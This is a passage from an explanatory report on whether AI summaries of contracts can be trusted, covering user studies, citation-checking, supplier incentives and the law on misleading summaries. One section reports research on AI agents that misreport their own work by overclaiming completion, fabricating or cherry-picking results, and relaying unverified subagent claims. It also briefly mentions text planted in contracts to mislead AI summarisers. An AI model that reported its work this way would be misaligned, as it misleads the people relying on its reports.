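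In the trial with parents, people in the plain-text group typically looked at the policy for 10 seconds, yet 81.5% of their answers agreed that they had fully read it or felt they understood it. They were badly overconfident without any summary. Perhaps skimming leaves confidence high, while after 16 minutes of hard reading, as in Sun and colleagues' control group, people notice how much they haven't understood.

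### Studies that recorded only opinions

For *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System*, Beauchemin and Khoury (2026) had 154 students and employees of Laval University spend 30 minutes with a system that explains Quebec car insurance. The system retrieves relevant passages, and OpenAI's o3 model writes the answer. A Canadian insurance company helped fund the research.

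Users rated about 82% of the system's 3,759 answers positively and under 3% negatively. They reported high satisfaction and trust, and rated the system's potential to make them more autonomous higher than its effect on their understanding. In the survey, users said whether their understanding had improved, but nobody tested it.

The study doesn't measure the system's error rate, and the 3% of negative ratings can't be used as an estimate because users can only mark down the mistakes they notice. One user reported that the system had invented an exclusion in the standard insurance form, and another got two contradictory answers to the same question. The more knowledgeable participants found these errors, but participants who knew less about insurance trusted the system about as much as they did. Participants as a whole scored well above the Quebec public on insurance literacy (73 against 54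 out of 100), so ordinary customers would probably notice fewer mistakes.

Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, watched and interviewed 22 people in Germany who used PRISMe, a browser extension that rates privacy policies with GPT-4o and answers questions about them. The researchers also checked its answers. Participants thought they understood policies better, but the study did not test their understanding.

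The researchers found faults in 60 of PRISMe's 368 chat answers about privacy policies (16.3%). Only five contained hallucinations, though one recommended a service with worse privacy. Another 12 left out relevant information unless the user asked for it explicitly, and 12 repeated the policy's reassuring, marketing-like language. Another 13 were incomplete because the software had loaded only part of the policy without warning the user.

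Seven of the 22 users wanted detailed information and tended to ask for evidence from the policy. Another seven were new to the subject or wanted only a quick overview, and the researchers consider them the most vulnerable to hallucinations. The sample is small, but these categories match the pattern in the insurance study that people who know least about a document have the most to gain from an explanation and are least able to question it.

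Human-written summaries can also seem clearer than they are. In the unfinished preprint *Signed, Sealed,... Confused*, Soneji, Panda and colleagues (2025) surveyed 499 Americans about the one-sentence labels that volunteers at Terms of Service; Didn't Read use for common terms. Each person rated five labels, and their self-rated understanding averaged 7.42 out of 10.

Respondents then rated whom each term favoured, from −10 for the company to +10 for the user. Their ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.07. One label makes users responsible for any loss from downloading materials. People rated their understanding of it at 9.6 out of 10, but their ratings of whom it favoured had a standard deviation of 7.21, so some apparently thought it helped the user. Each label had only about ten raters on average, so any single example is weak evidence. But this kind of misunderstanding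 is serious in a contract, because a buyer can understand the wording of a liability cap without realising which party it protects.

### What quizzes and pacing change

Ma and colleagues tested whether a website could get people to understand a policy before agreeing to it. They randomly assigned one of six formats to each of 293 parents of children aged three to eight. In the timed formats, parents had to stay on each page or slide for at least five seconds. To pass the quiz, parents had to get at least 80% of the answers right without looking back at the policy.

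| Format | Parents | Passed first time | Average score | Claimed to have read or understood it | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46 | 17.4% | 52% | 81.5% | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 47 | 19.1% | 54% | 81.9% | 19.1% |
| Highlights with simple explanations | 48 | 20.8% | 54% | 86.7% | 40.8% |
| Plain text, then timed slides on the key terms | 48 | 41.7% | 60% | 88.5% | 31.2% |
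| Highlights on six timed pages | 49 | 30.6% | 63% | 87.8% | 24.5% |
| Highlights with explanations on six timed pages | 55 | 14.5% | 52% | 85.5% | 43.6% |

The slides, which recapped the key terms as questions and answers, are the closest thing here to a summary. They more than doubled the pass rate, and parents who saw them spent a median of 70 seconds on the policy instead of 10. Simple explanations beside the text didn't help on the first attempt, even though most AI summaries are meant to simplify legal language.

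These differences are less certain than they look. The average scores didn't differ significantly between the groups, and after correcting for multiple comparisons, only the gap in pass rates between the slides and the bottom row remained significant. The paper also describes a six-question quiz but reports individual scores such as 0.14 and 0.71, which are 1/7 and 5/7.

Parents in three groups had to review the policy and retake the quiz if they failed. Of the 113 who retook it, about two-thirds improved but 29 passed. Parents' claims to have read or understood the policy barely varied between formats, so asking buyers whether they understand a contract is a poor substitute for asking them what it says.

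Understanding didn't seem to change the decision either. In the three groups where parents could consent whether or not they passed the quiz, 107 of the 110 who failed it consented (97%). The paper contrasts this with a consent rate of 87.4% among parents who passed, but that figure includes the groups with retakes. In the same three groups, 31 of the 32 parents who passed consented (also 97%). Perhaps the policy was acceptable, or perhaps parents had decided before they read it. Unlike the privacy-policy test by Bucher and colleagues, the trial didn't include good and bad policies to choose between, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

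### How often people open the source

A link to the contract helps only if readers follow it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems and recorded how they used the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Students' satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5.

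The questions were on general subjects, such as why leaves change colour, and the students had nothing at stake in the answers. A buyer with money at stake might click more. But these students had been told to judge accuracy, and people signing a contract on screen usually get less encouragement to check.

Links that readers don't open may even do harm. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that sources beside an AI answer made people more confident in their responses, although people often didn't check the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked citations trusted the answers less. When participants checked citations that the researchers had assigned at random, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (average ratings of 7.55 and 7.73). Checking may have exposed the bad citations, but people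 who already distrusted an answer may also have been more likely to check its citations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The effect of extra work is another reason to show the contract clause next to each statement in a summary.

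Trained professionals also sometimes fail to check sources. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that a King's Counsel in Australia apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria for citing AI-invented judgments in submissions for a murder case. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 authors admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers didn't check references thoroughly.

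In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders described misleading summaries as harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One asked legal research tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a real case, but misstated what the case said. The lawyer found this out only by reading the case.

Coming across AI errors may make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often, though nobody observed their checking. Incidents, interviews and surveys can't show what share of errors lawyers catch. The study of AI-drafted messages measured that share, but among doctors.

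### What an approver can do in ten minutes

Ten minutes isn't enough for the full checking procedure, but it is 60 times as long as the typical parent spent on the plain-text policy. None of these studies tested the following steps together, so the routine is an inference from their separate results. For the buyer of the software agreement, it could go like this:

1. **Minute 1:** Make sure that the tool had the whole agreement, for instance by asking it to quote the last line of the final schedule and comparing that with the file. PRISMe gave 13 incomplete answers because it had loaded only part of a policy.
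2. **Minutes 2 and 3:** Read the summary, close it, and write down the total price, the last day to cancel, the ways to leave early and the most you could lose. Most parents said that they understood the policy, and most failed the quiz.
3. **Minute 4:** Ask the tool directly about anything you couldn't fill in. Some of PRISMe's omissions came to light only when users asked.
4. **Minutes 5 to 8:** Open the clauses on price, renewal and liability, including section 14.3, and read what they say. The public defender's example shows why it isn't enough to see that a clause exists. Choose these clauses before you start, because the students rarely followed links when left to themselves.
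5. **Minute 9:** Next to each of the three terms, write whom it favours and what it could cost you. People who rated their understanding of a term at nearly 10 out of 10 still disagreed about whose side it was on.
6. **Minute 10:** Approve only if every answer is filled in and matches the contract. Otherwise, send the open questions to the supplier or a lawyer. Set this rule in advance, since 107 of the 110 parents who failed the quiz and were free to consent did so anyway.

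## Who writes the summary and who bears the loss if it is wrong

The ten-minute routine is the same whoever wrote the summary, but the buyer should expect different mistakes depending on the author's interests. A buyer given a false summary by the supplier also has legal claims that a buyer misled by a chatbot doesn't. For the software buyer, the biggest financial question is who pays the $147,005 for a fourth year that the summary left out.

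### What each author gains from a signature

The supplier has the most obvious interest. It earns $385,788 if the buyer signs, and another $147,005 if the buyer misses the cancellation deadline. Suppose the buyer has a 20% chance of missing the deadline if they know about the renewal, and a 60% chance if they don't. Leaving the renewal out of the summary then raises the supplier's expected revenue by 40% of $147,005, or about $58,800. The supplier may still include the renewal, to keep the customer or avoid a lawsuit.

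| Author | Gain from a signature | What may limit the bias | What to check most carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | The price, plus the fourth year if the buyer forgets to cancel | Repeat business, and liability for false statements | Whatever costs the buyer money |
| The signing platform | Senders who keep paying because people complete their agreements | Its reputation among signers | Anything that would make a signer hesitate |
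| The AI agent that negotiated the deal | No money of its own, but its training may have rewarded reports of success | Its developer's tests for false reports | Concessions, and instructions it failed to carry out |
| An independent model | Nothing, if the buyer pays the same either way | Not needed | Ordinary errors and omissions |

A model is independent only if nobody who profits if the contract is signed pays for the summary or writes the model's instructions. The same model could have written all four summaries, so its brand name is weak evidence of independence.

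Independence doesn't make a summary complete either. Models with no stake in a deal still miss rare clauses, and an outside model doesn't have the negotiation history. If the supplier promised by email to drop the renewal clause and then left it in the final draft, only the agent that received the email could point out the discrepancy. The buyer has good reason to want that agent's account, as long as it is accurate.

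### What Docusign tells senders

Docusign presents its AI summaries to signers as a way to understand what they are signing. On an undated page about the same features, however, it promises senders "faster completion and a higher conversion rate" under the heading "Drive conversion". Docusign says there that confusion causes hesitation, which leads to abandoned agreements, but it gives no figures for these claims.

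A conversion rate is the share of people sent an agreement who sign it. If 1,000 people receive an agreement and 800 sign, the rate is 80%, whether or not those 800 knew about a renewal clause. If a clear warning led 50 of the 800 to turn down a bad deal, the rate would fall to 75%, and the warning would look like a failure.

A company that promotes its summaries by saying they raise completion rates has less reason to measure how often they lead someone to refuse to sign. But none of this is evidence that Docusign's summaries leave out bad news. A good summary can speed up signing by answering people's questions, and a signer who gets an unexpected bill may well blame the platform.

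The contract terms are much more cautious than the marketing. Docusign (2025) gives no warranty of any kind in its AI terms for AI output, which expressly includes summaries. It warns that the output may be incorrect and makes the customer responsible for checking its accuracy, "including through human review". The terms also exclude liability for output to the extent that it includes the customer's data, which a summary of the customer's contract presumably does. This version dates from 12 August 2025, five months before the signer summaries launched, but it covers AI features in the e-signature service generally.

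Software companies often disclaim warranties in this way, but it is odd to make the customer do the checking, because the customer is the account holder, who for a signing request is normally the sender. In the software deal, the supplier would therefore have to check the buyer's summary, even though it gains $147,005 if the summary omits the renewal. The supplier also can't check the answers to a signer's questions beforehand, because the tool writes them in real time.

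The terms also apply to website visitors and users, as defined in Docusign's separate site terms. If those definitions include people who only sign, Docusign could argue that signers, too, get no warranty and have to check the summary. As between Docusign and the sender, the sender owns the summary, which could matter in a dispute over whose statement it was.

### How accurately agents report their own work

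An AI agent that summarises a deal it negotiated is reporting on its own work. The evidence on how well agents do this comes from agents that write software or run research experiments, so it applies only indirectly to negotiated deals.

*MCAIR* (2026) gives a useful definition of the main failure. An agent's final report is unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, but the record of the agent's actions does not support that conclusion. Each condition is judged yes or no. *MCAIR* does not treat this mismatch as proof that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

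Suppose the buyer had told the agent to get a three-year deal with no automatic renewal. The agent accepts the renewal and reports, "Agreed: three years, liability capped at 12 months' fees." The report is unfaithful because it strongly implies that the agent followed its instructions. But if the buyer had never mentioned renewals, the agent would have followed its instructions, and the same report would pass. This test therefore misses material terms that the buyer didn't think to ask about.

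*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 false or unsupported claims into four broad categories. The examples from contract negotiation in this table are hypothetical:

| Category | What it could look like in a negotiated deal |
|---|---|
| Misreported observation | "The final draft has no renewal clause", when it has one |
| Misattributed evidence | "Section 9 limits the price rise", when the limit appeared only in an email |
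| Overstated success | "The supplier accepted all your requirements", when it refused one |
| Faulty explanation | "The renewal is harmless because you can cancel at any time", when the notice period is 90 days |

The researchers started from cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. The 339 claims therefore can't show how often agents make such mistakes, and they exclude mistakes that nobody questioned. They do suggest that asking an agent for the clause behind each claim is worthwhile.

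The same research points to a risk in long negotiations. An agent that resumes work in a new session depends on earlier records, so a false claim in one session can become an assumption in the next. If the agent noted in March that the supplier had agreed to drop the renewal clause, its summary in May could repeat this even though the clause is still in the contract. The agent should write its summary from the final contract rather than from its notes.

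*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the user or developer wants. That is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites a finding that the share has grown over time. This could happen even if inaccurate reports became rarer, as long as other kinds of misalignment declined faster.

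The figures for research agents look worse. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which about 80% of the inspected cases contained fabricated or invalid experimental results. Those cases may not be typical, and the agents are now old. A 2026 case study called InnovationEval is closer to a contract summary. Its agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. After the evaluator removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

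An agent could summarise a negotiation in the same way. If it accepted the renewal in return for a lower first-year price, a report that mentioned only the discount would be true but would hide what the buyer gave up. The buyer can ask the agent what it conceded and where that appears in the contract.

Developers acknowledge that their models can overclaim. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models (the reports published with new models) include scores for false claims that a task is complete. Anthropic acknowledges in one card that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, helper agents that do part of the work, without verifying them. A negotiating agent that had a subagent read a contract's schedules could therefore repeat "nothing unusual in the schedules" without checking them itself. OpenAI's card for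 GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic, and the independent evaluator METR also reports that models overclaim.

*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, an outside commentary on the forum LessWrong, interprets Anthropic's own tests as showing a considerable gain in honesty over Opus 4.7, especially when the model works as an agent. This suggests that error rates measured on older models may overstate those of newer ones, but the later warning about Opus 5 is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone.

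*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* suggests that training is one cause of unfaithful reports. Developers can fairly easily reward an agent for correct code or a finished task, but measuring whether its report was faithful is harder. Similarly, a signed contract is easy to count as a success, but someone has to read the contract to find out what the summary left out.

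### Contracts that summarise well and bind harshly

The supplier often drafts the contract, so it can influence the summary even when the buyer's own model writes it. Arbel says firms already write for customers who don't read, using terms that are "Hardly Interpretable but Dependably Enforceable", and warns that they may change their drafting to get around AI readers.

Length alone protects such terms less than it used to, since a model can read 60 pages in seconds. But a drafter can still spread a harsh rule across several clauses, each of which looks ordinary, so that no single sentence states the result. These hypothetical examples show the technique:

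| What the contract contains | Likely summary | What the buyer is bound to |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2 sets "an initial period of three years". Schedule 4 makes further periods follow automatically | "The agreement lasts three years" | A fourth year, unless the buyer cancels in time |
| Section 5 fixes the "Base Fee". The definitions put support and storage under "Service Charges", which the supplier may raise | "The price is fixed" | A total price that can rise every year |
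| Section 11 lets the buyer cancel at the end of the term. Section 22 accepts notices only by registered letter | "You can cancel at the end of the term" | A renewal, if the buyer cancels by email |

Each summary is based on an actual clause, so a reader who follows a link to that clause will find apparent support. The drafter can also run the contract through popular AI tools before sending it, to see which terms they report. A buyer is more likely to catch the problem by asking about outcomes, such as "What is the most I could owe after the third year, and under which clauses?", because the model then has to combine the clauses that the drafter separated. Some contracts may also contain text planted to mislead a summariser, so an AI summary that shows no problems in a stranger's document deserves extra caution.

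It is uncertain how suppliers will respond to AI assistants in practice. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated 30 car-rental markets in which language models played the customers, their assistants and six sellers. The rental agreement had 20 clauses and included an add-on costing up to $12. As with the software renewal, but on a smaller scale, the seller charged for it automatically unless the customer cancelled before a deadline stated deep in the agreement. Sellers could move the charges to an appendix or make cancellation harder. They could also earn a transparency badge by listing the charges openly and keeping the cancellation process clear.

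Customers without an assistant read the terms on 82.5% of days, but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. They cancelled in time on 93% of rentals with an assistant that could advise but not cancel, and on 97% with one that could cancel for them. Knowing about a deadline wasn't enough, and having a concrete plan accounted for most of the improvement. A summary that reports the software buyer's October 2029 deadline is therefore more useful with a calendar reminder attached.

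When half the customers got assistants that could cancel, sellers mostly cut fees and raised the daily rate, by $4.40 on average, rather than hiding the charges. Nearly all of them held the badge. Customers with assistants saved $8.70 a day, compared with the $13.70 they would have saved if sellers hadn't reacted. Drafters may therefore stop hiding terms when enough customers can find them.

But these simulated customers read far more than people do. Huang and Xiao cite field research in which 0.1% to 1% of shoppers opened the terms. In another version of the simulation, where the customers didn't read, sellers made cancellation harder at half the storefronts. Requiring customers to cancel by phone cut the assistants' success to 13% at most. The buyer's summary should therefore include how to cancel, as well as when. The customers and assistants ran on Qwen3.8-27B and the sellers on Gemma-4-31B,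 so the results are only a hypothesis about real markets.

### When the supplier's summary misleads the buyer

A signature normally binds the buyer to the whole document, including clauses the buyer didn't read. Courts sometimes call this a duty to read. The rule lets both sides rely on one text. Without it, anyone who regretted a contract could claim to have read a different summary. No reported decision from 2025 or 2026 seems to address whether a wrong AI summary releases someone from a contract, so buyers have to work from older rules.

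The main exception is misrepresentation. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a court will generally let a party cancel a contract if the other side made a false statement of fact that helped persuade it to sign. Usually the statement must have been important or dishonest, and the party that signed must have been entitled to rely on it. The court may also award damages.

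If the supplier wrote "Three years at $120,000 a year", the statement about the price is false. The renewal is harder to judge, because "three years" correctly describes the initial period and the summary doesn't mention what happens afterwards. A party to a commercial deal doesn't generally have to volunteer every unwelcome fact, but a half-truth can count as a false statement. A supplier comes close to making one if its "summary of key terms" gives the length of the deal but not its renewal. "The agreement ends after three years" would be a much clearer example of a false statement.

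The supplier would probably reply that the buyer had the full agreement and that a company spending $385,788 ought to have read it. Many commercial contracts also include a clause confirming that the buyer hasn't relied on any statement outside the document. These clauses don't always work, particularly against fraud, but they make the buyer's claim harder to win.

Cancelling the agreement a week after signing is fairly simple, but by October 2029 the buyer has used the software for nearly three years. The buyer may then prefer damages, which could be less than $147,005 if the software is still useful in the fourth year.

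If the supplier sent the agreement through Docusign, the buyer would also have to show that the AI summary was the supplier's statement. The supplier switched on the feature, owns the output under Docusign's terms, and took on the job of reviewing it, all of which help the buyer. The supplier could answer that it never saw the summary and that a machine wrote it without instructions to mislead anyone. Docusign's terms don't settle the question, because they cover Docusign's dealings with its users, not what the supplier told the buyer.

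### *CIGNA v. Amara*: a misleading summary of a pension plan

The U.S. Supreme Court's *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011) is the clearest decision here on a summary that contradicted the document. Before the insurer CIGNA replaced its employees' pension plan in 1998, a newsletter told them that the new plan would "significantly enhance" the retirement program and that the company wouldn't save money from the change. The new plan actually saved the company $10 million a year, although CIGNA later said it had spent the money on other benefits.

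The new plan left many employees worse off. Janice Amara had already earned a pension of $1,833 a month from age 55, but CIGNA's opening deposit in her new account would have bought her only $900 a month. The plan also moved the risk of falling interest rates from the company to its employees. The trial court found that CIGNA had intentionally misled them. One internal document described a focus on "NOT providing employees before and after samples" of the changes.

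The US federal law ERISA requires pension plans to give members an understandable summary that is accurate and complete enough to inform them of their rights. The Supreme Court held that this summary gives information about the plan but doesn't set its terms, rejecting the government's argument that courts could enforce the summary as part of the plan. Justice Breyer feared that if all summaries were binding, administrators would write them in lawyers' language to protect themselves, which would defeat the summaries' purpose.

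The employees could still get help, because another part of the law allows the traditional remedies of courts of equity, which developed to address unfair results under ordinary legal rules. The Court identified three remedies that might apply and sent the case back without choosing among them.

| Remedy | What the court does | Main condition | The software buyer's unmentioned renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
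| Reformation | Rewrites the terms | Fraud or mistake. For fraud, the hidden or inserted content must have materially affected the contract | Possible if the supplier fraudulently hid the renewal. The court could remove it |
| Estoppel | Holds a party to what it said | The other party relied on the statement and suffered for it | Possible if the summary said that the deal ended after three years, and the buyer missed the deadline as a result |
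| Surcharge | Makes a trustee pay for a loss | A breach of the trustee's duty caused actual harm, even without reliance | Very unlikely, because a supplier isn't the buyer's trustee |

The decision is of limited help to the software buyer. ERISA requires summaries for employee benefit plans, but no similar duty normally applies to business software. Reformation and estoppel exist outside pension law, but the buyer would have to prove more than an omission. Some of the conditions in the table come from the official summary printed with the decision, which begins with a warning that it is not part of the Court's opinion.

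### When the buyer approves what an agent agreed

If the buyer's own agent wrote the bad summary, the supplier has usually made no false statement. The buyer may instead have an argument based on ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that this means agreeing afterwards to something an agent did without authority. The principal is then bound as if the agent had had authority all along. DeMott was the reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which isn't a statute but is a summary of US agency law that courts often follow.

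Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification doesn't bind someone who lacked knowledge of material facts without realizing it. The rule predates the Restatement. In 1897, the Arkansas Supreme Court held in *Martin v. Hickman* that ignorance of material facts made an alleged ratification invalid. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Section 2314 of the California Civil Code lets a principal rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts.

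This sounds like the ideal rule for someone who approved a deal on a bad summary, but it applies only when the agent lacked authority. Three versions of the software deal show how much depends on that:

- **The agent negotiates and the buyer signs.** The signature is the buyer's own act, so there is nothing to ratify, and the renewal binds the buyer.
- **The agent has authority to accept the deal and does so.** The agreement binds the buyer before the summary arrives, so a mistake in the summary comes too late to matter.
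- **The agent accepts the renewal against instructions, and the buyer then approves the deal on the twelve-word summary.** The renewal is a material fact that the buyer didn't know, so the buyer can argue that the approval wasn't binding.

Even in the last version, the supplier has several arguments. It could argue that the buyer knew a twelve-word summary must leave things out and chose to take the risk, so the buyer wasn't "unaware" in the sense of section 4.06. If the buyer led the supplier to believe that the agent could accept the deal, the agent's apparent authority might bind the buyer without any ratification. And if the buyer wrote "approved" to the supplier, and the supplier reasonably relied on this by turning away another customer, the buyer might be unable to deny the ratification.

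The buyer's behaviour after learning the truth also matters. DeMott explains that a court may infer consent when a principal keeps the benefits of a deal, but accepting money or property isn't always enough. In a Colorado case she describes, a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority and took the money. The client then got $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The court held that accepting this payment didn't clearly ratify the settlement, since nothing in the paperwork indicated that it would. In *Martin v. Hickman*, the principal resold the property before learning that the agent had exceeded his authority, so receiving it and profiting from it wasn't ratification either.

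By that reasoning, using the software before discovering the renewal shouldn't count against the buyer. A buyer who finds the clause in November 2029 and keeps using the software through 2030 is in a much weaker position. Objecting in writing as soon as they find the clause would be safer. The argument applies to the approval of the whole deal, not just the renewal, so a buyer who succeeds might also lose the discount and the liability cap.

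These rules may not apply to an AI agent. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another. A court could treat the AI as the buyer's tool and its acceptance as the buyer's own act, so the buyer would have nothing to ratify.

The same definition can leave the buyer without compensation. The Restatement describes agency as a fiduciary relationship, so the agent must act loyally for the principal. A human broker who hid the renewal could therefore owe the buyer compensation. With an AI agent, the buyer would have to claim against the company that provides it, and that company's terms may disclaim responsibility much as Docusign's do. The same is true of an independent model that the buyer chose. Unless the provider promised accuracy, the buyer will probably bear the $147,005.

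### A summary that is part of the contract

EU telecoms law takes the opposite approach to the one in *Amara*. Article 102 of the European Union's *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018) requires phone and internet providers to give consumers a short, readable summary, free of charge, before they agree to the contract. Small firms and non-profit organisations get the same protection unless they expressly waive it. The summary must include at least:

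- the provider's name, address and contact details
- the main characteristics of each service
- the activation price and any recurring or usage charges
- the length of the contract and the conditions for renewing and ending it
- how far the service is designed for people with disabilities
- for internet access, a summary of required information on speeds and remedies.

The provider can't choose the layout either. The template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2243* (2019) has a fixed section called "Duration, renewal and termination", where the provider must give the length in months and any fees for leaving early. The price section must include tax and any temporary discounts. The template works like the checklist but is required by law, and it makes an automatic renewal hard to leave out by accident.

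The information in the summary then becomes "an integral part of the contract", and the provider can't change it unless both parties expressly agree. EUbusiness gives the same reading in its FAQ. A provider whose summary gives the price as €30 a month would therefore struggle to charge €32.10 in the second year because of a 7% rise that appears only in its standard terms. If the provider can't supply the summary beforehand for technical reasons, the contract takes effect only once the consumer has received the summary and confirmed their agreement.

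The software agreement is outside these rules because it isn't a phone or internet service. If it were, and the buyer were a small firm that hadn't waived its rights, a summary without the renewal clause would break Article 102. But the article doesn't specify what happens to the omitted clause. The buyer could argue that the contract length stated in the summary is now part of the contract and the extension isn't, but would have to look to national law or other parts of the Code for a definite remedy.

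The rules may soon move to a new law. On 21 January 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would replace significant parts of existing telecoms law (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Digital networks act legislation*, 2026). The law firm Jones Day expects the proposal to keep most of the current consumer protections, including the standard information for contracts (*European Commission Publishes Proposal for a Regulation for the Digital Networks Act*, 2026).

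A software buyer can seek similar protection by asking the supplier to attach the summary to the contract as a schedule. A clause giving the schedule priority over the rest of the contract would protect the buyer from the false price, but not from the missing renewal, because a summary that doesn't mention renewals doesn't conflict with a renewal clause. To cover the renewal, the schedule also needs a sentence such as "Only the charges and renewals listed in this summary bind the buyer."

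The supplier may refuse to sign that sentence, or add qualifiers until the summary is as hard to read as the contract, as Justice Breyer feared. But the request takes one email, and a refusal would give the buyer a good reason to read the schedules before October 2029.
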